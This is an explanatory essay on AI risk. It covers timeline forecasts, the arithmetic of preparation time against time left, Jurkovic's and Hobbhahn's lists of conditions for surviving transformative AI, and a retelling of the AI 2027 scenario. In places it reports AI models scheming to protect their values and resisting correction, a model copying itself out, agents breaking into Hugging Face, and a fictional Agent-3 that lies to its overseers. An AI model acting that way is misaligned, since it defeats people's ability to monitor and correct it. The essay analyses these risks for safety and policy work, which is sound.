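# Unmet conditions for surviving transformative AI, and what short timelines do to them

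## How much time there may be, and why it decides which conditions can be met

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody is known to have built it, and forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. Many people who work on AI risk think humanity will survive it only if certain conditions are met beforehand: protection against theft of the most capable models, working ways to supervise them, governments that can act, and some understanding between rival developers and between rival countries. Whether anyone can still meet a condition depends partly on money and will, but also on how long it takes to meet once work starts (its preparation time) and how much time is left before transformative AI arrives.

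Forecasters usually pick a level of ability and forecast when AI will reach it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do on computers. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Forecasters define these levels differently, sometimes very differently, and this causes a good part of their disagreement over dates.

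Frontier laboratories are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Oversight is people's ability to see what AI systems and their developers are doing and to stop them. It matters most where alignment is in doubt. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think the companies are not on track to align even an AI that could replace the companies' own researchers.

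### Two clocks

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and a short timeline puts that within about three years. For the conditions, it is more useful to consider two periods than the single date that public argument tends to focus on. The first period runs from today until AI automates AI research. The second, which researchers call takeoff, runs from then until superintelligence.

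The time until AI research is automated needs to be separated from the length of takeoff because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, with little or no human involvement. If that loop works well, takeoff could last only months even if automating research took decades.

The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), simulates both clocks together in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model's milestones are unusually exact. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first clock stops at a Superhuman AI Researcher, which exists, roughly, when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating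 AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a somewhat stricter bar than AGI as defined above.

A short takeoff can make a condition impossible to meet even if AI research won't be automated for many years. Suppose people go on doing AI research themselves until 2041, and takeoff then lasts six months. Work on protecting data centres against theft can start today, which leaves about fifteen years for it. But some work can't start until 2041 because it needs the automated researchers to exist, such as testing whether an oversight method works on them or using them to solve alignment. If that work takes two years, it will finish eighteen months too late.

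A sharp takeoff can also prevent political conditions from being met. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, points out that societies learned to regulate cars and guns from manageable harms. If AI made five years of progress in one, it could skip the intermediate failures that would otherwise have prompted legislators to act. A sharp takeoff also widens one developer's lead over the next. Under steady progress, a company one year behind stays about one year behind, but if progress accelerates, the first company to speed up could end up the equivalent of many years ahead. That makes racing more tempting when restraint would matter most.

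How long takeoff would last is even less certain than when it would start. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model to account for the training runs needed before software improvements take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations to account for other delays the model might have missed. He also reduced the probability of long takeoffs, because the model leaves out AI that speeds up chip design and production, and including it would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely.

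Ord doubts that there will be an explosion at all, because progress might flatten as complexity rises. He argues that even a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre would resemble a brilliant graduate, and would take anywhere from six months to 20 years to become able to do a given senior job. That delay could matter a great deal for the labour market. It is less reassuring about the risk of a laboratory losing control of a system, which might not need years of professional experience to do damage.

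### Where the forecasts stand in December 2026

Until early 2026 METR's time horizon served many forecasters as their main yardstick. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, compares models with skilled people on the same kinds of task. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's table of January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, had GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. The doubling time was 89 days since 2024, against about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. (A correction in March cut recent values by up to 20%.)

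METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it reported only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March.

Longer tasks would raise that ceiling, but the measure has other problems. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the horizon on software tasks with easy-to-check results at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, where its author had expected a factor of about 4. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, the horizon was shorter than METR's by a factor of 2 or 3. Those estimates mean that one model's horizon can vary by a factor of 40 or more with the kind of work. No one knows which horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would, so the AI Futures Project looked for other anchors during the year.

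METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released in November, draws on staff interviews and about eleven weeks of analysis of the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, though human researchers still control the process.

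This is the best outside evidence yet that the first clock is running fast, but it is still thin. It covers only one company and concerns what METR calls "well specified tasks" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), while much of research is not well specified. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR disclosed this and added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

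Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published their new forecast five days later. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland's team used this to derive an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In August, even the most aggressive distribution from their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and their probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and both imply that most of the takeoff would happen within months.

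The estimates come from several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste, roughly the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Fitting an exponential curve to self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. The full model, limited to simulated histories that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use overlapping data, much of it from Anthropic.

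The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved considerably in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were later. The group's December 2025 model then put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that change by years within twelve months can still be the best available, but nobody should plan as if the latest one were settled.

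Others also revised their forecasts in November, though not all by as much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A laboratory that works twice as fast because of AI reaches the next model sooner, but whether that model doubles the speed again depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and warns against treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. These revisions are not independent, because most of them are reactions to a single document about a single company,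 and outsiders cannot check the document's most informative parts.

Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil late in the month. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge and that either was high enough to require a plan. That seems right, because a 20% chance of such AI within about two years is a short timeline by the standards of almost any other policy field.

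Ord's case is for broad timelines. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from roughly three years to beyond a hundred. He defines transformative AI more narrowly than the comparison with the industrial revolution does, as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of scientific and technological progress. His reasons, as he gave them in July, are these:

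- AI keeps saturating benchmarks, but nobody knows how many layers of ability lie beyond the current one.
- Spending on computing power cannot go on growing at recent rates, because chip factories take years to build.
- The recent leaps came mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer and training can loop. An AI learning to run a café at a profit has no such check.
- Research may need rare new concepts that current systems have not shown they can produce.

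METR's later findings count against part of this. AI now seems to speed up AI research substantially, and METR saw no significant bottleneck. The findings mostly don't weaken the point about checkable answers, because Ord would expect the gains to appear first on well-specified tasks. He also does not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

The longest forecasts come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a large panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), conducted in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote 2050 without that condition, but the experts' numbers imply only about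 a 40% chance of AGI by then. The survey's definition of AGI also requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation where AI fell short could delay the date for years after AI had automated its own research. The institute has written that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

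In late July 2026, the community forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each from more than 1,700 forecasters. The four-year gap comes from the wording of the questions. Like the panel's answers and Ord's, these forecasts were made before METR's November assessment.

### Preparation time against time left

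People meet a condition in time if its preparation time, D, is shorter than the time left, T. Nobody knows T, so the most anyone can give is a probability, P(T > D).

For illustration only, suppose a condition takes D = 24 months to meet, and T, the number of months until AI arrives, follows an exponential distribution. This means that if AI has not arrived yet, its chance of arriving in the next month is always the same. With a median of m months, the chance of finishing in time is P(T > D) = 2^(−D/m). If the median is 18 months, which from December 2026 falls in mid-2028, that chance is 2^(−24/18), or about 40%. If the median is 24 years, matching the panel's forecast of 2050, it is about 94%. Giving the two forecasts equal weight puts the chance at about 67%.

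The formula depends only on the ratio of D to the median. Cutting the preparation time from 24 months to 12 raises the probability from 40% to 63%, and so does stretching the median from 18 months to 36. Pacing takes the second route by deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without a full stop, so that safety work can keep up. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody does this on any substantial scale. A slowdown is an unusual condition because meeting it gives more time to meet all the others.

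The exponential curve is a simplification that understates the chances of short jobs that start now and overstates those of long ones. Lifland and colleagues put much of their probability in 2027. A distribution bunched around an 18-month median would give a six-month condition more than the 79% chance that the formula yields, and a 24-month condition less than 40%.

T also differs between conditions. Protection of model weights has to be ready by the time a model worth stealing exists, which may be before takeoff begins. Work that needs automated researchers can only be done during the takeoff. D is measured from the day work starts, so starting a year late has the same effect as the work taking a year longer.

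If survival requires several conditions at once, multiplying their separate chances would be a mistake, because they share one deadline. When teams work on the conditions in parallel, the odds of meeting them all in time depend on the slowest one, and speeding up the others does not improve those odds. It therefore matters which conditions are necessary, and that is disputed.

Long projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that the risk of AI arriving first might cut the expected value of a project lasting five years by a fifth, or even by half, but he considers that acceptable if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good. Applying the same formula to his median of 2038 gives a loss of about a quarter. Mowshowitz says a plan should hold up whether or not the crucial events come in 2027. Judging a condition by that test requires an estimate of D, so the cases below give a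 preparation time where one is known.

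## A list of unmet conditions from December 2024, and how it has held up

The AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* on 22 December 2024, when his median forecast put AGI at the end of 2027. The essay is about what people should do if that forecast is right, and doesn't argue for the forecast itself. It draws on workshops with around 50 participants, though Jurkovic calls the result mostly his own thinking. It lists four prerequisites for humanity's survival that nobody had yet met, a list he says is not meant to be exhaustive.

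He defines AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, which is close to the definition given earlier. He thinks the exact wording matters little, because AI would meet almost every definition soon after automating AI research.

### The four conditions

The longest entry is a sensible takeoff plan. Jurkovic expected AI agents to do most of the research at the leading companies from 2027 on, and he saw no company with a vision for handing the work over safely. The companies had published no default plan for which research areas their agents would take on. If the person who first scopes out that research misunderstands AI safety, even a large population of well-meaning agents may fail to align the next models. The companies also had not committed computing power to safety research in advance, so it could end up with too little. Jurkovic thinks giving it 25% of a company's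 computing power instead of 0.1% might make a large difference.

The takeoff plan also includes companies' safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Jurkovic found the requirements around SL-4 and SL-5, the top two of five levels of protection against theft, unclear enough to let a company cut corners during takeoff. The plan also includes the science of control, which he called very underdeveloped. He uses "control" to mean handing work to AI agents safely, or being able to tell that it isn't safe to do so.

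State-proof cybersecurity would hold even against a government's hackers. Jurkovic argues that without it, bad actors could steal the weights of very advanced systems, and events would become extremely unpredictable, because the thieves might misuse the model and less careful organizations could use it to build advanced AI of their own.

Humanity also needs a way to survive global tensions. AGI would upset the military balance and might give one country or company a decisive strategic advantage, enough to overpower everyone else. Jurkovic put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at around 15%, mostly because of the tension he expects during takeoff. He points out that some of the Cold War's close calls, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, followed shifts in the strategic balance. Superintelligence would be a far larger shift, and he is unsure whether officials will realize this.

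The remaining condition is to do nationalization right. Jurkovic expected the US government to take over or closely supervise the companies around the time of AGI. If it moved only after AGI, the confusion could lead to bad decisions in a project already changing fast. He also expected a moment in 2025 or 2026 when politicians would want to lock the laboratories down. Without a good plan ready by then, people without the relevant expertise would write one in a hurry. Officials would also appoint the wrong people to run the project unless they already knew the real experts. A takeover that pushed out the safety staff could leave nobody able to make the models safe.

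Jurkovic does not estimate how long any of this would take to put in place.

### Shorter lists

In early January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research took up the same problem in *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). He imagines a company that fully believes it will build AGI by 2027 and will carry out any plan he gives it, as long as the plan delays it by no more than three months. He thinks the outcome will be catastrophic by default unless the company achieves at least two things.

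One requirement is security at SL4 or higher by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. It has to cover both the weights and the algorithmic secrets that would let a rival catch up on its own. If someone steals the model, or the model copies itself out, most other safety work loses its value, because nobody can guarantee that whoever runs the copy will apply it. The other requirement is that the first AI to speed up alignment research significantly, say tenfold, isn't successfully scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Hobbhahn would accept a scheming model if people could detect the scheming or keep it from working. He hopes the AI that meets this requirement could then compress 100 years of human safety research into less than one.

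Most of his plan serves the second requirement. Current models write out their reasoning in words, and if that text faithfully reflects why a model acts, monitors can read it and raise an alarm. Hobbhahn wants developers to preserve faithful written reasoning even if doing so doubles the cost of ordinary use and makes high-stakes use up to five times as expensive. If it disappears anyway, developers would have to rely mainly on control methods that assume the model is misaligned and don't depend on its written reasoning. He admits that the plan is inconsistent, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months might refuse those costs too.

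Hobbhahn and Jurkovic both require secure model weights and a safe way to hand research over to AI. Hobbhahn's list looks shorter partly because he assumes several conditions that Jurkovic lists.

| | Jurkovic, December 2024 | Hobbhahn, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure weights | Condition | Minimum requirement, with algorithmic secrets |
| Safe delegation of research to AI | Condition | Minimum requirement |
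| Computing power for safety research | Condition | Assumes leaders will use the first such AI for safety |
| No war | Condition | Assumption |
| Government | Must nationalize well | Assumed to guard the project, with no major new laws or treaties |
| Slowing down | A way to pause, outside the list | At most three months |

Hobbhahn acknowledges that these are assumptions, and he wants as many of them as possible to hold. But if a war would derail his plan, the plan depends on peace as much as Jurkovic's does. He proposes no work to make the assumptions come true.

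A commenter under his post made a related objection, that Hobbhahn assumes governments will not react in time and so leaves out work that would make the US government more likely to get involved, or to do something useful once involved. The commenter would add demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior policymakers, and a plan for what trailing companies should do if one company pulls far ahead. The US government has sometimes taken a sudden interest in a security problem, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the commenter thought nobody should be confident that AI would be different.

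Hobbhahn had two earlier lists to build on, a checklist by Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and one from Holden Karnofsky's 2022 "nearcast", which imagines transformative AI arriving soon in a world much like the present one. Like Hobbhahn's plan, both deal mainly with what a developer should do, so they also cover governments only thinly. He thought the lists were insufficient for the stakes, though he did not think Bowman or Karnofsky had meant to write an extensive plan.

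### What a three-year horizon leaves out

Jurkovic's rule is that only the things people need to get done before AGI deserve attention, because AGI can do the rest. The rule works only if the AGI does what people want, so it depends on the takeoff plan. He grants that people and AI might work side by side for about a year after AGI, but he doesn't think this changes much. It could change a good deal, because a year is long enough to finish some of the work that his rule says must come before AGI.

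Such a rule excludes slow projects. Hobbhahn thinks a company probably can't implement all the SL5 recommendations within two or three years, so it would have to choose among them. He gives low priority to working out the fundamentals of alignment first, because he considers that too risky a bet if time is short. He suggests that researchers might instead write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out later. He would also like the companies to have a safety culture that perhaps only militaries have today, but he thinks they can't build one in time, so he considers plans that tightly restrict most employees.

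Some security measures take a few years to develop, but a company won't need them until AI automates its research. Hobbhahn expects a company to have them in time only if it is already acting with a lot of foresight.

Short timelines also favour insiders. Jurkovic tells outside researchers to multiply the importance of their work by the probability that a leading company will use it, and suggests asking, as a test, whether anyone would share it in the company's internal chat. He leaves "the AI safety community" off his list of important players because he thinks outsiders without much money, standing or other capital will have little leverage. He expects outside safety researchers to become irrelevant after AI takes over the research, because the most important knowledge will be kept secret for national security reasons.

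One reader asked why anyone should bother if AGI was so close, arguing that one person could shift the outcome by at most 0.1%. Jurkovic answered that short timelines may make the problem harder to affect but also leave it more neglected, so each additional person adds a larger share of the total effort. He said policy could absorb many more people, which is in some tension with his view that outsiders have little leverage.

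Others reject the trade itself. In a written debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a researcher who signs as Tsvi argues that people working on existential risk put too much into plans that help if AGI comes within ten years, at the expense of plans that help if it takes longer. Jurkovic's own forecasts show how much the usefulness of a long project depends on the timeline. A four-year project that began in December 2024 would end in December 2028, which is a year too late by the forecast he held when he wrote the list, but a year early by the one he held fourteen months later.

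### His predictions against events

Jurkovic wrote his forecast as a story with dates, so readers can check it. He expected AI to score around 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of June 2025. He expected AI assistants to do most two-hour software engineering tasks competently by the end of that year, and multi-day ones by the end of 2026.

Jurkovic thought his predictions for 2025 had held up pretty well. He had slightly overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. He had also overestimated public attention and scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

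The prediction that AI would competently do most two-hour tasks by the end of 2025 was roughly right if "competently" means succeeding half the time, but clearly wrong if it means doing work an employer would accept without checking. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured that model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success, but only 27 minutes for 80% success. The 50% figure comes from METR's own tasks. Redwood Research estimates that horizons on random tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter, which would reduce the figure to between 1.6 and 2.4 hours if the same discount applied to this model.

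His mistake about public attention has a plausible explanation. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (December 2025) called 2025 a year of astonishing advances that had become less visible to most users. The gains were largest in coding agents, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, never use, and current models were already more than good enough for the average question. Political will was supposed to follow public alarm, so the mistake also affects his list of conditions.

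The story's predictions for 2026 were more accurate on capability than on politics. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, at a 50% success rate, is at least 16 hours, or two working days. Jurkovic also predicted that employees at the companies would be "thoroughly freaked out" by the end of the year. That is hard to judge, but The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

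In Jurkovic's story, the government locks down the AI companies in late 2026, bringing them under oversight "bordering on nationalization", but this did not happen. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Trump administration was encouraging AI companies in November 2026 to police themselves on safety, and the president disagreed with the call to slow down. Nationalization may still happen, but the moment for which Jurkovic wanted ready-made plans has not arrived on his schedule, and Hobbhahn's assumption of no major change in governance has so far been more accurate.

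### From three years to five, and back

On 12 February 2026 Jurkovic added a note to the essay, moving his median for AGI to the end of 2029 but keeping his recommendations. He wrote that his numbers for 2025 had been a bit too bullish, and that the progress that did occur had less effect than he expected on both AI adoption and the speed of AI research. He had warned in the original essay that good benchmark results would be only weak evidence for a three-year timeline, because AI can do well on benchmarks without having comparable effects in the real world.

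On 17 November 2026, Jurkovic returned to his earlier median for AGI of around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and gave METR's report on Anthropic as the main reason. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), a sequel he had published four days earlier, puts the median for superintelligence perhaps in early 2028 if nobody intervenes to slow development. In it he cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that the scenario *AI 2027* does not reach the speed-up METR observed until around March 2027. On that measure, reality was some months ahead of a scenario that Jurkovic already considered extremely bullish.

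In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that a large revision in response to METR's report is probably wise, but that needing one shows the earlier estimate was mistaken, since the companies had been saying much the same for months. He has a point, but there is reason to be cautious about applying the report beyond the laboratory. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR estimated the actual acceleration in progress at 1.9 times. The figures cover different periods, but the gap resembles the one that led Jurkovic to lengthen his timeline in February.

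The sequel's central claim is conditional. The leading company may solve alignment during takeoff. In a substantial share of the cases where it doesn't, Jurkovic thinks only aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months, which means between May and November 2027, would avoid catastrophe. He believes most non-technical people in AI safety are working on things that will not pay off by then, and he would move them to one of three efforts:

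- persuading the companies to slow down or pause without government involvement;
- lobbying California for a law or executive order that does the same;
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, but only if there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

He recommends that technical people outside the companies measure AI progress and how the companies allocate computing power, to provide a basis for a pause. He also recommends that they investigate incidents for evidence of risk. He still wants some people to work on alignment and control in case superintelligence does arrive soon.

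In 2024 slowing down was not among Jurkovic's four conditions. He mentioned a system for pausing only as a precaution, in case a company could not show that its agents were safe. Two years later he puts slowing down ahead of almost everything else, and he credits outsiders with some of the leverage he denied them in the first essay, as lobbyists and independent evaluators. In shorter posts he argues that a pause within the United States needs little new technology, because evaluators could mostly verify it with kinds of access that companies have already granted. He expects chip-level verification to matter more for an international pause. He also thinks companies can practise pausing on a small scale first, and should start now.

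He doesn't claim that success is likely. He puts the chance of a sane global agreement on AI development above 20%, and the chance that the companies race into recursive self-improvement within three years above 50%. He acknowledges that under his California route, companies could leave the state to escape the law. But he thinks they would lose months of progress and many employees by moving, so even a law that drove them out would slow them down. He gives a 50% chance to another incident like the Hugging Face one before July 2027, but the federal route depends on a disaster about ten times worse.

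### Are these really prerequisites?

A prerequisite, strictly, is something without which survival is impossible. Whether the conditions are prerequisites in this sense can greatly change the chance of survival. Suppose there are four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being in place in time. If survival requires all of them, its chance is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If any one of them is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

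But the conditions are not independent. They share a deadline, and a serious government or a frightened industry would help with several at once. If one common cause makes all four succeed or fail together half the time, with equal probability, and they are independent the rest of the time, the chance that all four hold rises to about 28% and the chance that at least one holds falls to about 72%. With complete correlation, both would be 50%, and it would no longer matter whether all four were needed or any one was enough.

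"Prerequisite" can also be read more loosely, so that a missing condition lowers the chance of survival without reducing it to zero. If each unmet condition halves that chance, and survival is otherwise certain, the independent case gives 0.75⁴, or about 32%. All these inputs are invented. But if two readers have the same beliefs about how the work is going, the one who takes "prerequisite" literally will arrive at about a fifth of the figure reached by the one who takes it to mean "important".

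Jurkovic's reasons mostly support the softer reading. He puts the risk of nuclear war within ten years at 15% without a solution, which leaves an 85% chance of avoiding one. Doing nationalization right matters only if nationalization happens. A theft of model weights makes things "extremely unpredictable", which is alarming but not necessarily fatal. Safe delegation of research is the strongest candidate for a strict prerequisite, because a scheming AI that designed its own successors could undo everything else. But a developer could avoid even that need by not delegating the research.

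That would take time, and several proposals treat time as a substitute for other conditions. Kokotajlo's Plan A, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. He thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time and that the present course does not provide it. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the problems this slowdown is supposed to ease, including loss of control, mass unemployment and governments having too little time to work out policy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would halt dangerous gains in capability, while keeping today's safe applications available, until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. Safe delegation and the other conditions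 would then be tests for when to resume development, with no deadline for meeting them.

Time can't replace every condition, though. If a company pauses and somebody steals its best model, the thief doesn't have to pause. A verified international slowdown also requires the United States and China to cooperate, which is a large part of surviving global tensions. So a slowdown could make up for an unfinished takeoff plan, but it makes secure weights and working diplomacy more important. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants a pause until both alignment and security are much better, which treats time as a way to meet the other conditions. Mowshowitz adds that he has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027.

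### The view that the conditions are not needed

The best-known case against this way of thinking is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organizations and laws adapt slowly however fast the inventions come. Society would then have time to respond to harms as they appear, and they think it should aim for resilience. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted hands, because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile. On their view, even a well-executed nationalization would be a danger in itself.

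Part of the argument is that intelligence alone does not give anyone power over the world. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* attributes this view to policy experts more generally. If this argument is right, a very intelligent system would still need money, equipment and people's cooperation, and would meet resistance in getting them.

*My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that new technology is hard to adopt but disputes how long adoption will take. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. Early AI has spread faster than the PC in nearly every way, so the essay estimates a rough median of ten years between AGI and its adoption across the economy. The gap could be shorter because AI can help organize its own adoption.

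Even if the gap were 20 years, it would protect against only some of the dangers on Jurkovic's list. A laboratory can hand its research to AI without waiting for hospitals and law firms to adopt anything, and a thief can copy weights on the day training ends. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would make a takeoff plan unnecessary only if AI research resisted automation in the way they expect the wider economy to. METR's finding at Anthropic counts against that, at least for well-specified tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a stronger answer to the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, since armies also have to buy, test and learn to use what AI invents.

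Another argument is that alignment is turning out to be manageable even if progress is fast. Hobbhahn gives some evidence for this. The standard methods, which train a model on human or AI ratings of its answers, have worked better than he expected back in about 2020, and models now infer what users want more reliably. If ordinary training were enough to make the first automated researchers trustworthy, much of the takeoff plan would require no extra work.

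Hobbhahn finds the same evidence less reassuring. In experiments by Anthropic and Redwood Research, and in follow-up work at Apollo, models trained to be helpful, honest and harmless had absorbed those values so thoroughly that they were willing to scheme to protect them. The training affected the models more deeply than some people thought possible, but it also made them less willing to accept correction. A model that resists changes to good values will resist just as hard if its developers got the values slightly wrong.

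If the sceptics are right, acting on some items on the list would do much more harm than acting on others. Protection against theft benefits any company with valuable secrets, and fewer routes to nuclear war are welcome whatever happens with AI. A pause would delay real benefits, and a government takeover would concentrate power in a way that is hard to reverse. Doubts about short timelines or the difficulty of alignment are therefore much stronger reasons against those two measures than against better security.

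## The AI 2027 scenario, in which the conditions fail one after another

A list like Jurkovic's doesn't show which condition has to come first, or what happens to the others if one is missing. Scenario writers have to settle both questions, because they must put events in order and decide what everyone involved would do next. Governments also use scenarios to plan. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives policymakers several possible futures and compares them on scales such as capability, security and cooperation.

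In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues took a bigger risk by writing out a single course of events month by month, which splits into two endings only in October 2027. They began with the present, kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are wargames where players act as the people involved. They meant the scenario as a prediction and do not recommend either ending.

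Through 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up its own development, and AI 2027 says progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than depicted.

### From the theft to the vote

The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and DeepCent, its Chinese counterpart. In early 2026 OpenBrain's security keeps out only low-priority attacks, which is level 2 of the five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. The company is still far from being able to defend against states. Its model Agent-1 already makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster, and a thief who stole the weights could speed up their own research by nearly as much. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace.

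In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. White House officials had just seen what the model could do. Someone suggested nationalization, but they settled for stricter security terms in a defence contract. The unmet condition is security that can withstand a state. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has that security by December 2027, about ten months after the theft.

The theft also weakens other conditions. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. In May the government requires security clearances at OpenBrain, and the company sidelines or fires people who sympathize with AI safety, for fear they might talk to the press. The UK's AI Security Institute had been promised access before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only releases outside the company as deployment, so the institute learns nothing. By summer few people outside the company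 and the White House know enough to object.

DeepCent was about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and is two months behind in August 2027, helped by stolen weights and China's decision to pool its companies' research. By then OpenBrain's AI speeds up algorithmic progress 25 times, so two months can contain about four years of progress at the old rate, and Washington does not want to give up that lead. China has a tenth of the world's AI computing power, against a fifth for OpenBrain alone, and expects to fall further behind. It sounds out American diplomats about arms control and gets nowhere, because they would rather extend the lead. The missing condition here is an understanding between the two countries, without which a pause at OpenBrain looks like it would only help DeepCent.

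Meanwhile, a technical failure that has little to do with China has been developing. In March 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. This makes the model far more capable, but researchers can no longer read its reasoning and have to ask it for a summary. No leading company was known to have done this when the scenario came out. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the first automated researchers still think in mostly faithful English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". Hobbhahn's plan also depends on models reasoning in mostly faithful English.

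OpenBrain's alignment plan has three steps: align Agent-3 with existing methods, check that this worked, then use Agent-3 to align its successor. In April the first step partly succeeds. Agent-3 has learned to do what looks good to its overseers, though it isn't plotting against anyone. The check is inconclusive, because the test results fit a trustworthy model and one that is biding its time equally well. Researchers catch it lying less often as training goes on, which could mean that it has become more honest or better at lying. With no reliable test of alignment and no rule against proceeding without one, the company goes on to the third step anyway.

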